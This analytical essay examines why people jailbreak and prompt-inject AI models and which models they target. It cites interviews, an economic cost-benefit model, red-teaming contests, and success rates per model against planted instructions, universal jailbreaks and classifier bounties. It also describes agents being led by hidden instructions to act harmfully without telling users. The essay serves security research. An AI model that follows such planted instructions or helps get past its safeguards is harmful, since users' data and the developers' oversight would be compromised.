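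Pliny the Prompter, a famous pseudonymous jailbreaker who also calls himself Pliny the Liberator, publishes jailbreaks for new models. Refusals themselves provoke him: "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," he told VentureBeat (2024). He described each new jailbreak as a personal victory over a company's researchers and resources. Stronger safeguards may make a model a more attractive target for someone like him, because defeating them is more impressive.

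Pliny also gave less personal reasons. He wanted people to realise that filters achieve little, and to get useful or funny material that models would otherwise refuse to produce. He also thought that removing AI's "chains" might reduce the risk of a future conflict between humans and sentient machines. He was earning money from contract work, including some red teaming, so his reputation may also have helped him financially.

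Money doesn't seem to be his main motive, though. He later declined to take part in a $30,000 jailbreaking challenge set by Anthropic, according to *Jailbreaking AGI*, a December 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast. He objected to how it worked and wanted the resulting data to be public. The episode's notes are admiring and leave out Anthropic's side of the dispute, but turning down a chance at the prize fits his stated belief in openness.

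Verbal abuse of chatbots is less clearly connected to attacks. A user who insults a chatbot after a wrong answer breaks no restriction and gains no access. But the same insults can become an attack if the system learns from them, as Tay did. Some abuse also tests limits, since people may want to see whether a polite chatbot will answer back.

Neither the interviews nor the survey asked about abuse, so the evidence on it comes mainly from the posted conversations with Lee Luda and the large chat-log collections. Counts of harassment and toxic language in those sources can't separate anger from amusement, sexual interest or prejudice. This matters because anger at mistakes should become less common as chatbots improve, but there is no obvious reason why the other motives would.

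### People who attack models for a living

Professional testers often use the same methods as hobbyists, but their employers usually choose the target. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 15 people who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Six worked for technology companies, five did research at universities, two worked for independent testing companies and two were involved in government projects. Twelve dealt mainly with systems that produce text.

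*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports how researchers who study red teaming became interested in it. Some had taken part in competitions, while others had seen ordinary users attacking chatbots, noticed an unsolved technical problem, or responded to their organisation's needs. One wanted to check whether models met the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. These are their reasons for studying attacks, and their motives for carrying out attacks could be different.

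Paid testing can be unpleasant in a way that the hobby usually isn't, because a red-teamer may have to play the part of someone trying to produce harmful material, whereas a content moderator looks at what others have made. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) warns of risks to testers' mental health and notes that many have insecure jobs. It recommends that testers have a routine for leaving the role after each session, and that employers present the work as part of a larger effort to protect people.

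*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) studies testers who belong to groups that models may stereotype. Their experience helps them recognise harmful answers that others might miss, but the work can require them to simulate prejudice against people like themselves. The paper argues that developers should treat these testers as experts instead of as interchangeable workers, and notes that there is little psychological research on red-teamers.

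Hobbyists can quit when they stop enjoying themselves, but paid testers may have to keep attacking a model that is dull, distressing or already thoroughly broken. Interviews with professionals are therefore useful for learning how people attack models, but they provide little evidence about which models attract attackers who are free to choose their targets.

### Whether people give their real reasons

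People tend to describe their motives in a flattering way. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees talked about wanting to "subjugate" AI systems, then worried about how this would look and said, "Maybe don't put my name on that data point." The researchers removed even his participant number. Others may have wanted similar control without saying so. Hobbyists in the study often judged an attack by whether the model obeyed, which is compatible with curiosity but also with enjoying power.

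Concern for the public is an especially hard motive to check, because people who want attention behave in much the same way. Either motive can lead someone to post a jailbreak as soon as it works. A person who cared only about safety might report the flaw privately first, although some hobbyists believe that companies respond better to public embarrassment. Pliny told VentureBeat that open jailbreaking was a public service and that companies had been impressed by his work.

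The survey was anonymous and its questions were about mildly embarrassing behaviour rather than crime, which should have made people more honest. But it relied on memory and offered no answer such as "to hurt someone". It can't show that malicious users are rare. Even if only one in a thousand people who try to get round a refusal wanted to cause serious harm, a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could have many of them, and a survey of 906 people would probably include none.

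Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of what they found, and suggest that "exploring a new technology" would often be more accurate. They argue that developers could sometimes relax the rules or offer an experimental mode instead of blocking every attempt. They also point out that curiosity can cause damage in some settings, even when no harm is intended. For example, an employee might persuade a company chatbot to reveal colleagues' salaries as a game.

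The choice of word greatly affects how many attacks are counted. The survey's definition of a jailbreaker includes both a novelist who rephrases a request for a violent scene and a criminal who disguises a request for malware. Counting only people who intend harm would exclude the novelist, but providers rarely have the information needed to determine intent.

### What draws hobbyists to a particular model

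Inie and colleagues link the sudden growth of jailbreaking in late 2022 to two simultaneous changes, better writing from the models and a chat window that let anyone use them. Several interviewees were fascinated by what the new models could do, but it isn't possible to tell from the interviews how much of the growth came from this fascination and how much from easier access.

Novelty also attracted attackers. People published failures of each major new model within hours of its release. Pliny posted a jailbreak for GPT-4o about four hours after OpenAI presented it on 13 May 2024. Like Bing Chat, GPT-4o was both very capable and brand new, so it is hard to tell which quality attracted him.

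Pliny said his favourite jailbreak was the one for Claude Opus, because of how creative and funny the model could be and how widely the jailbreak worked. That is a preference for ability, but standard tests of reasoning or programming don't measure creativity or humour. He said models were hardest to break when they accepted only voice or had filters that wiped the whole conversation, and he named DeepSeek and Copilot as examples of models with such filters. In those cases, the difficulty came from the software around the model.

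## Why a more capable system might, or might not, attract more attacks

Hobbyists may attack a model because it is new or hard to break, but a fraudster or a rival company needs the attack to be worth the effort. A simple economic account of that decision implies that a more capable model could draw more attacks, fewer attacks or different attackers, depending on how well the provider protects it and what else the attackers could use.

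### When an attack pays

According to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Criminals don't need unusual motives for this to be true, only different costs and benefits from other people. If q is the chance of conviction, F the punishment converted into money, Y the income from the offence and U the satisfaction that money brings, then

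expected satisfaction = q × U(Y − F) + (1 − q) × U(Y)

If every extra dollar brings the same satisfaction, this reduces to Y − qF, the income minus the average punishment. An attack on an AI system may also fail, and it takes time and money whether it fails or not. Replacing Y with the chance of success (p) times the value of success (V), minus the cost of trying (C), gives a condition for when an attack pays:

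pV > C + qF

This simplifies Becker's account, in which the attack must also be worth more to the attacker than the alternatives. For someone who wants malware, those might include attacking a different model, using one that doesn't refuse, or writing the program by hand.

The penalty for attacking an AI system is often small. A user who breaks a chatbot's rules usually risks losing only their account, and a thief using a stolen key risks only the key owner's account. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment. If that also holds for AI users, providers would deter more attackers by catching a larger share of them than by imposing harsher penalties on a few.

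Capability mainly raises V, the value of a successful attack to the attacker. A model that can write complex software is worth more to a malware author, or to someone trying to copy the model, than one that constantly makes mistakes. It may be worth no more to someone who just wants a screenshot of it saying something rude. Safeguards lower p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and raise C, the effort an attack takes.

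Reach brings more potential attackers into contact with a system, and it lets a method work in many places once someone has found it. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express this in a formula for attacks on ordinary software:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of developing it

An attack on a program with 10,000 users probably costs less to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular software, even though its makers usually protect it better.

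### An invented example

Suppose an attacker can choose between an older model and a stronger one with better safeguards, and faces no penalty. The numbers are invented and could be in dollars.

| | Older model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success (V) | 100 | 400 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cost of trying (C) | 20 | 60 |
| Expected value (pV) | 50 | 40 |
| Net result (pV − C) | Gain of 30 | Loss of 20 |

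The stronger model is worth four times as much to the attacker, but attacking it loses money on average. The attack would become profitable if the chance of success rose above 0.15, since 0.15 × 400 = 60. The chance would have to rise above 0.225 for the attack to beat the gain of 30 from the older model. At chances between those two figures, an attacker who could reach only the stronger model would attack it, while one who could reach both would choose the older one.

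Attackers also differ in what they want. If someone needs a task done that the older model can't do, only the stronger model is useful. At a 0.1 chance of success, the attack makes sense for that person if the result is worth more than 600. A few attackers with very valuable goals may therefore keep attacking a well-protected model after most others have stopped.

The result could reverse if the stronger model were used in more products. If one method worked on it in three separate products, each worth 400, the expected value would be 120 and the net gain 60, twice the gain from the older model in a single product. An observer who saw attackers move to the stronger model might attribute the move to its capability, even though the number of products caused it.

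### Attackers prefer cheap methods

In practice, the cost of finding a jailbreak varies widely even among leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested the flagship models of four companies in July 2026 for the research organisation FAR.AI. They called a jailbreak "universal" if it worked on more than 75 per cent of harmful requests in at least one of five dangerous fields. Using random combinations of known techniques, they could find a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

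All four were among their makers' most capable models, so the differences probably reflect how much each company had invested in safeguards. The tests left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, so Claude and GPT could still have weaknesses that a patient attacker would find. The dollar figures are for a search with a ready-made toolkit, and an attacker without one would have to build it.

Attackers would weigh the resources an attack takes against the likely reward. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can therefore protect a model by making attacks take more resources, as well as by making them less likely to succeed. They compared three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, the largest with 14 times as many parameters as the smallest. An attack that needed heavy computing succeeded within ten steps on 99 per cent of harmful requests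 to the smallest model and 73 per cent of those to the largest. For an attack that used ready-made templates, the figures were 99 and 94 per cent. All three models are tiny by commercial standards, but if larger ones behave the same way, size alone gives little protection against the attacks that need the least computing.

Attackers also seem to use methods that take little effort. Researchers have published many attacks that rely on gradients, calculations of how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved such an attack. They also obtained data from a security company whose AI system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike the pages it had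 been trained on, and among the rest the researchers found tricks that had been around for decades.

A 2021 contest suggests why attackers might avoid more sophisticated methods. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that people's time matters more to an attacker than the number of queries, which researchers had usually used to measure an attacker's effort.

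The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove nobody uses gradient attacks, which might leave no recognisable trace. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their conclusion for systems that detect network intrusions, citing their work without adding a new search for incidents. Still, if most attackers start with easy methods, a sophisticated defence that leaves one easy method working will deter few of them.

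### When difficulty is part of the reward

Becker counts "psychic" income as well as money, so his account also covers people who attack for fun. Interviews with jailbreakers suggest that some value a difficult target. For these people, a better safeguard lowers p but may raise V.

Suppose a hobbyist enjoys the work, so C is zero, and values beating the older model at only 50 because thousands of people have already done it. Beating the stronger model would be worth 1,000 in pride and reputation. If the chances of success are still 0.5 for the older model and 0.1 for the stronger one, the expected rewards are 25 and 100. The hobbyist therefore prefers the stronger model because of the same safeguards that deter the profit-seeker. But if the chance of beating the stronger model fell to 0.02 and the prestige stayed the same, its expected reward would be only 20, and the older model would be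 the better choice.

Persistent hobbyists also raise the number of attempts. Someone who keeps trying until an attack works needs an average of two attempts if each has a 0.5 chance of success, and ten if each has a 0.1 chance. A provider could therefore record more attempts on a model that is harder to attack successfully, even if fewer people attack it.

Apple's computers once attracted attackers in a similar way. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) argued that the Mac's reputation for security gave a successful hacker greater "bragging rights", while criminals made their money from Windows. Researchers broke into Macs at an annual hacking contest in 2009, 2010 and 2011, but they also won large cash prizes, so the challenge was not their only reward.

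### Why Windows had more viruses than the Mac

For years people disagreed about whether Macs had few viruses because Apple built them better or because few people owned one. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when criminals would turn to the Mac. He assumed that all Windows users had antivirus software that stopped 80 per cent of new malware, that no Mac users had any, and that every computer was worth the same amount, v, to a criminal. If f is the share of computers that aren't Macs, the two targets are equally attractive when

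(1 − 0.8) × f × v = (1 − f) × v

The value v cancels out, leaving f = 5/6. Criminals should therefore switch to Macs once Macs make up more than one-sixth of all computers. The equation doesn't include the quality of Apple's software, so Macs could have been just as easy to infect as unprotected Windows computers and still have had almost no viruses.

In April 2012 a program called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs, when their market share was about 11 per cent, according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012). The journalist Andy Greenberg, in an article reproduced by MacSurfer, suggested that antivirus software had become better than O'Donnell assumed. With a detection rate of 93 per cent, the market share at which O'Donnell's calculation predicts attacks on Macs falls to 6.5 per cent. Macs had passed that share years earlier, so the revised calculation predicted the outbreak too early, whereas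 the original had predicted it too late.

The effort of switching could explain the delay. In Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, the computer scientist Stefan Savage pointed out that criminals who attacked Windows already had tools, markets and shared knowledge, and would have to learn new skills to attack Macs. Antti Tikkanen of the security company F-Secure saw little difference in security between recent versions of the two operating systems. He thought a lack of ready-made tools kept the number of Mac attackers low.

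These arguments support the idea that popularity can attract attacks even when the more popular product is no worse. They are less useful for predicting the effect of capability, because O'Donnell assumed that all targets had the same value. He told Computerwoche that his model might not work for smartphones because of this assumption. AI models also differ in what they are worth to an attacker.

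The equation can be extended to include value. Imagine an attacker who plants instructions that work on only one of two AI assistants. Using the values and chances of success from the invented example, and ignoring costs, the stronger assistant becomes the better target when its share of users, s, satisfies

0.1 × 400 × s > 0.5 × 100 × (1 − s)

The stronger assistant is the better target only if its share is more than about 56 per cent. If the two assistants were equally well protected, it would need only 20 per cent. A highly capable system with a small share can therefore be a better target than a popular one, unless its safeguards cancel out its extra value.

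### When attackers use AI themselves

Better AI can also reduce the work an attack takes. Carlini and colleagues explain that criminals have usually had to choose between a generic attack on millions of people and a tailored attack on one valuable target, because tailoring takes human effort. A language model can do some of that tailoring for each victim. It can also search for flaws in little-used programs that no human attacker would have time to study.

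Such attacks don't need a reliable model. If one attempt in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues considered some of these attacks too expensive to use widely, but expected prices to fall. A small OpenAI model already outperformed the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in emails, at less than a hundredth of the price. Carlini and colleagues also thought that models were still worse than human experts at finding flaws. That assumption is harder to rely on since Cisco Talos's 2026 records of experts finding many new flaws with AI.

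Cheaper attacks would weaken the connection between reach and risk, because a small company's chatbot could become worth attacking. They would also make it harder to tell whether capability attracts attacks. If attacks on AI systems rise after a powerful model is released, the model may be a more attractive target, or attackers may be using it to attack other systems. The second explanation would be more likely if attacks on old and weak systems rose by the same proportion.

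### Reasons why capability might matter less

Criminals may not need to attack the strongest model if they can download one that is nearly as good. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that two open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months across a wider range of abilities in early 2026.

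Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, and no provider can close a user's account. GLM-5.2, one of the two models that AISI tested, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. One conclusion, reflected in the title of Uren (2026), *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is that restricting a single powerful closed model matters less when others can soon do the same work.

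Suppose the invented example also includes an open-weight model that offers a value of 250, always complies and costs 50 to set up and run. Its net gain is 200, compared with 30 from the older model. To match that, an attack on the stronger closed model would need a 0.65 chance of success instead of 0.225. Attackers can also switch between closed models, and Timm and colleagues warn that people blocked by one model could "shop around" for another.

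This argument applies only to people who want a model's output. Someone who plants instructions in an email wants the victim's data, which no downloaded model contains. A company that wants to copy abilities that open-weight models lack still has to query a closed one. Even for ordinary misuse, some people may prefer a closed model that is several months ahead if the task is just beyond what free models can do.

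Many attackers may also be content with a tool that is good enough. If a spammer in the invented example can earn 100 with either model, using the stronger one brings an expected loss of 50, because its safeguards cost more to defeat and its extra ability earns nothing. Forum users prefer ordinary programming help, which suggests that a stronger model would not make many criminal tasks more profitable. Attackers could also stay with a familiar model after a better one appears because of the habits and shared tools that Savage described.

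Greater capability could improve security, since a model that understands a request better may notice a disguised purpose, and a provider can use a stronger model to monitor accounts. That would lower p and raise q. But further training can also make a model easier to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, a small open-weight model, at successive stages of its training. The template attack succeeded on 50 per cent of harmful requests after the model had learned from example answers, and on 90 per cent after two further stages.

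### Predictions that data could refute

These arguments lead to five predictions. Most of the data needed to test them belongs to AI companies.

1. *If a provider offers two models with the same price, reach and safeguards, the stronger one will receive more profit-seeking attacks per conversation.*
2. *Distillation will follow capability more closely than pranks will.* Copiers should move quickly to a new model that is better at the skill they want, while the rate of pranks per user should change little once the publicity fades. The prediction fails if copiers stay with older models when they could use the new one, or if both kinds of attack rise equally and stay high.
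3. *If a provider strengthens the safeguards on an unchanged model, profit-seekers will leave sooner than hobbyists.* Some of the profit-seekers should then appear on less protected models. A similar fall in both groups would suggest that difficulty has little appeal for hobbyists.
4. *The release of a good open-weight model will reduce attempts to misuse closed models for tasks that it can do.* It should have little effect on indirect prompt injection. If misuse of closed models continued at the same rate, substitution would be weaker than its supporters think.
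5. *Connecting an assistant to email or payments will attract more planted instructions than giving it a stronger model with the same connections.* The opposite result would suggest that these attackers care more about capability than about what a system can reach.

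## Public contests and controlled tests of how easily models are attacked

Contests and laboratory tests supply most of the public figures on an attack's chance of success, which anyone attacking for profit has to consider. They are much less useful for learning which systems attract attackers, because entrants attack the systems that carry a prize. In a 2025 contest and its 2026 successor, the organisers also hid the models' names, so nobody could choose a target for its fame or ability.

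### Two contests on AI agents

In 2023 a worldwide contest called HackAPrompt invited people to make language models stop following their instructions. Later contests have focused on agents, which can take harmful actions as well as write harmful text.

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, ran a public contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes how entrants tried to make simulated agents break their rules, for example by getting an agent acting as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. Entrants could attack through the chat or by planting instructions in material the agent would read.

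*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week follow-up contest in which attackers could use only planted instructions. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its reply gave the user no sign of it.

| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
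| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Entrants broke every model in both contests. The models and tasks changed between contests, and the later one set a harder test, so the similar success rates don't show that security stood still. The rates also depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. In the later contest, entrants could try out an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging, and 12.8 per cent of their 67,634 submissions succeeded.

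The earlier contest has the same problem. Zou and colleagues give an average success rate of 12.7 per cent per user session, while Gray Swan gives rates of 1.47 to 6.49 per cent for individual models. An average can't be higher than every figure that goes into it, so the two sources must use different denominators.

Entrants in the later contest knew more than a real attacker usually would. They could read the whole conversation that came before the planted text, and they knew which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn.

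Most models in that contest drew between 130 and 160 people. Each entrant saw the models under random false names and started with whichever came first in the list, so the even spread is not evidence that attackers are indifferent to capability.

Money probably wasn't the main reason most people entered. The 2025 prizes averaged about $86 per entrant, or less than ten cents per attempt. Gray Swan notes that entrants were also building reputations, and one who broke models 924 times now works for the company as a red-team engineer.

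### A harder contest with a smaller pool

Gray Swan's latest contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, released new scenarios each week until 2 November 2026 and offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that in the first contest, in September 2024, entrants broke some open Chinese models within minutes. He said models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever entrants could usually break them within about a day.

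Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the attacker may have to prepare a website or a forum post as well as find the right words. About 15,000 people still belong to Gray Swan's online community, but Fredrikson thinks the number would be falling if the company hadn't worked to keep them interested.

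This is some evidence against the idea that difficulty attracts hobbyists, but it comes from one executive who was promoting a contest. The extra difficulty also comes partly from the move to agents. Some of the people who lost interest may have enjoyed tricking a chatbot in conversation but not wanted to build fake websites.

### Anthropic's challenges to its filters

Anthropic has invited the public to attack a different kind of defence, a pair of classifiers that check users' messages and the model's replies for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), outsiders recruited through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne looked for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody found a jailbreak that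 worked on most of the questions.

Those early filters refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals in Claude's ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points but used 23.7 per cent more computing. It put this version online for a week in February 2025 and let anyone attack it. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

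The filters that survived thousands of hours of attack would therefore have been too strict for customers to accept. The difference in strictness may not explain the whole result, because the public challenge also involved different people and questions.

Even in a bug bounty, not all traffic is hostile. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests a later version of the filters, counts queries only from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5 per cent of the time. The other users might have joined the programme to use the model for ordinary work.

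Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, according to HEAL Security. Within days of the release, Pliny the Liberator announced that he had bypassed its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of his examples and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Fable 5 passes risky requests to the older, weaker Opus 4.8, which may have produced some of the answers.

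Pliny and Anthropic may have been judging success differently. A hobbyist can claim success as soon as a model produces something its developer meant to block, but someone planning real harm needs an answer that is correct, detailed and hard to find elsewhere. With a design like Fable 5's, that person could also get only partly past the newest model's filters and receive an older model's answer.

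### How long experts need

UK AISI measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, because a publicly known attack still worked on it. The later system took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

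That comparison covers only requests about biological misuse, which companies guard against unusually well. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the AISI team, reports a contrast almost as large within a single model. Jailbreaking it took about five hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A criminal who wants help with fraud may therefore find a new model no harder to jailbreak than an old one, however much its developer has spent on preventing biological weapons.

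AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then. In 2026 it found one for GPT-5.5 that took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had identified for the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

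Hours of expert work are a useful measure of how hard an attack is only while people do the work. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, the difficulty of another attack depends more on computing power and on how many suspicious queries the provider allows before it closes the account.

In July 2026 tests, FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 for about $58, or $24 for hacking requests alone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using the same toolkit would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. Expert attackers could do better than these figures suggest. For some models, expertise increased the number of working jailbreaks about tenfold.

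### Whether more capable models resist better

Both Gray Swan papers tested whether capability helps a model resist attacks by comparing attackers' success rate against each model with that model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between the capability of 13 models and attackers' success against them. More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in attackers' success. With so few models, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30 per cent of the time even if capability made no difference.

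The result of the 2025 contest was almost the same, with a squared correlation of 0.097. AISI's report and Davies' talk both quote this figure from the contest, so the three count as one result. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also describes data from the later contest.

Comparisons between individual models illustrate the weak relation between capability and resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar GPQA scores, but attackers succeeded on 8.5 per cent of attempts against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack in the 2025 contest.

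Capability seems to matter more among models from the same developer. In the later contest, attackers succeeded on 1.3 per cent of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0 per cent against the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 per cent against Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. Models in one family usually go through similar safety training, so comparing them removes some of the differences between companies, though a company may take more care over its best model.

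Anthropic's own documentation for Claude Opus 5 gives more recent figures for the chance that an attacker using planted instructions succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the documentation.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, its successor | 2.0% |
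| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable successor | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic's new model was much harder to attack than its predecessor, while OpenAI's new model was about as hard to attack as the one before it. Terra and Luna, which are newer than GPT-5.5 but less capable than Sol, were easier to attack than both GPT-5.5 and Sol, so newer models are not always harder to attack. The difference in how hard the two companies' models were to attack was far larger than the difference between either company's old and new flagship.

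Anthropic chose which results to publish, and those results favour Anthropic. AI companies also receive the attacks that Gray Swan's entrants use against their models, so later models may do well partly because their developers trained them on similar attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to find weaknesses and strengthen its models. It also reports that OpenAI's latest models have reached the top of the scale on commonly used tests. Those tests can no longer distinguish between good models, even if a new attack would.

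AISI warns that extra capability can make a system easier to attack. If a strong model can interpret a message that the weaker model monitoring it cannot, the monitor can miss the harmful exchange. The developer can correct this if it pays to improve the monitor.

### When the attacker is a model too

Human contests can't easily vary how capable the attackers are. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied attacker capability in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by having language models try to jailbreak other language models, in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. The more capable attackers were more successful, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

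Attacking models also did better if they scored well on social science questions, perhaps because this kind of jailbreaking resembles persuasion. Technical ability alone may be a poor guide to how dangerous an attacking model is.

If the difference in capability matters this much, it seems odd that capability had so little effect in the human contests. Skilled people may still have been better at manipulation than all the models they faced, so that no target had reached the point where success drops. The contests may also have hidden the effect of capability by comparing products whose developers had put very different amounts of work into safeguards.

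The results of Panfilov and colleagues imply that a new model is hardest to attack for people using old tools. An attacker with an equally capable model is at much less of a disadvantage. Criminals can download strong open-weight models within months of a closed model's release, so any protection from capability alone may not last long.

### Why jailbreaks and planted instructions give different results

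In the 2025 contest, planted instructions succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks in the chat. The difference was largest when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action, with success rates of 36.8 per cent for planted instructions and 4.2 per cent for direct attacks. The two kinds of attack involved different scenarios, so not all of the difference is due to where the instructions came from.

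Developers can often recognise a jailbreak by its subject. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed help with a biological weapon, so a filter can block the topic with little effect on other users. The harmful actions in the later contest looked much more ordinary. In one scenario, an attacker planted text instructing an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Users make the same request every day, and it was harmful here only because it came from a stranger. A filter for dangerous topics would miss it, so the model has to identify who gave the instruction.

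This may explain why protections against jailbreaks and against planted instructions have improved separately. Classifiers for weapons can increase the time a jailbreak takes from 10 minutes to 7 hours without affecting planted instructions. Training an agent to resist planted instructions can make it safer, but a patient user may still get it to write something forbidden.

Persistence also helps the two kinds of attacker differently. People who jailbreak a chatbot see each reply and can try again at once. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, found that models ranked in a different order when attackers could continue the conversation than when they could send only one message. How well a model resists single requests may therefore be a poor predictor of how it handles a persistent user.

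Attackers who hide instructions in an email may get only one try at each victim, and may never learn why it failed. The success rate of a single attempt matters most to them, and for Opus 5 it was 0.2 per cent. That is low, but an attacker can send the same email to many people. If 10,000 assistants with the same weakness read it, about 20 would follow the hidden instructions.

Repeated attempts on one target bring diminishing returns. In another Gray Swan test, a very strong planted attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases at the first attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Some situations must therefore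 be much harder to exploit than others, so an attacker who has failed fifty times may do better to try another target.

### Choosing between an older and a newer model

Someone who plants instructions for one particular assistant can compare the success rates directly. If the costs are equal and the attacker makes 15 attempts, a successful attack on Opus 5 must be worth 2.75 times as much as one on Opus 4.8 to make it an equally good target (5.5 ÷ 2.0 = 2.75). It could be worth more if Opus 5 had more users or access to more of their data. A successful attack on GPT-5.6 Sol needs to be worth only 4 per cent more than one on GPT-5.5, so a profit-seeking attacker would have much more reason to avoid Anthropic's upgrade than OpenAI's.

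For attackers who want a model's output and can switch between companies, a model's age matters less than whether it can do the task and how well its maker has protected it. Grok 4.5 and Fable 5 were both current in July 2026, but Grok was far easier to jailbreak. An attacker who only needs what Grok can do has no reason to choose an older model or to attack the best-defended new one.

An attack that beats the most robust model may also work on others, which gives attackers a reason to target that model even when their intended victims use something else. Dziemian and colleagues tried successful attacks on other models and found that those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each one. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which assistant the victims use could therefore gain more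 from one success against the hardest model than from many against easy ones. This would look like a preference for the strongest model in a provider's records, although the attacker might never use the method on that model again.

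## Comparisons between models and over time

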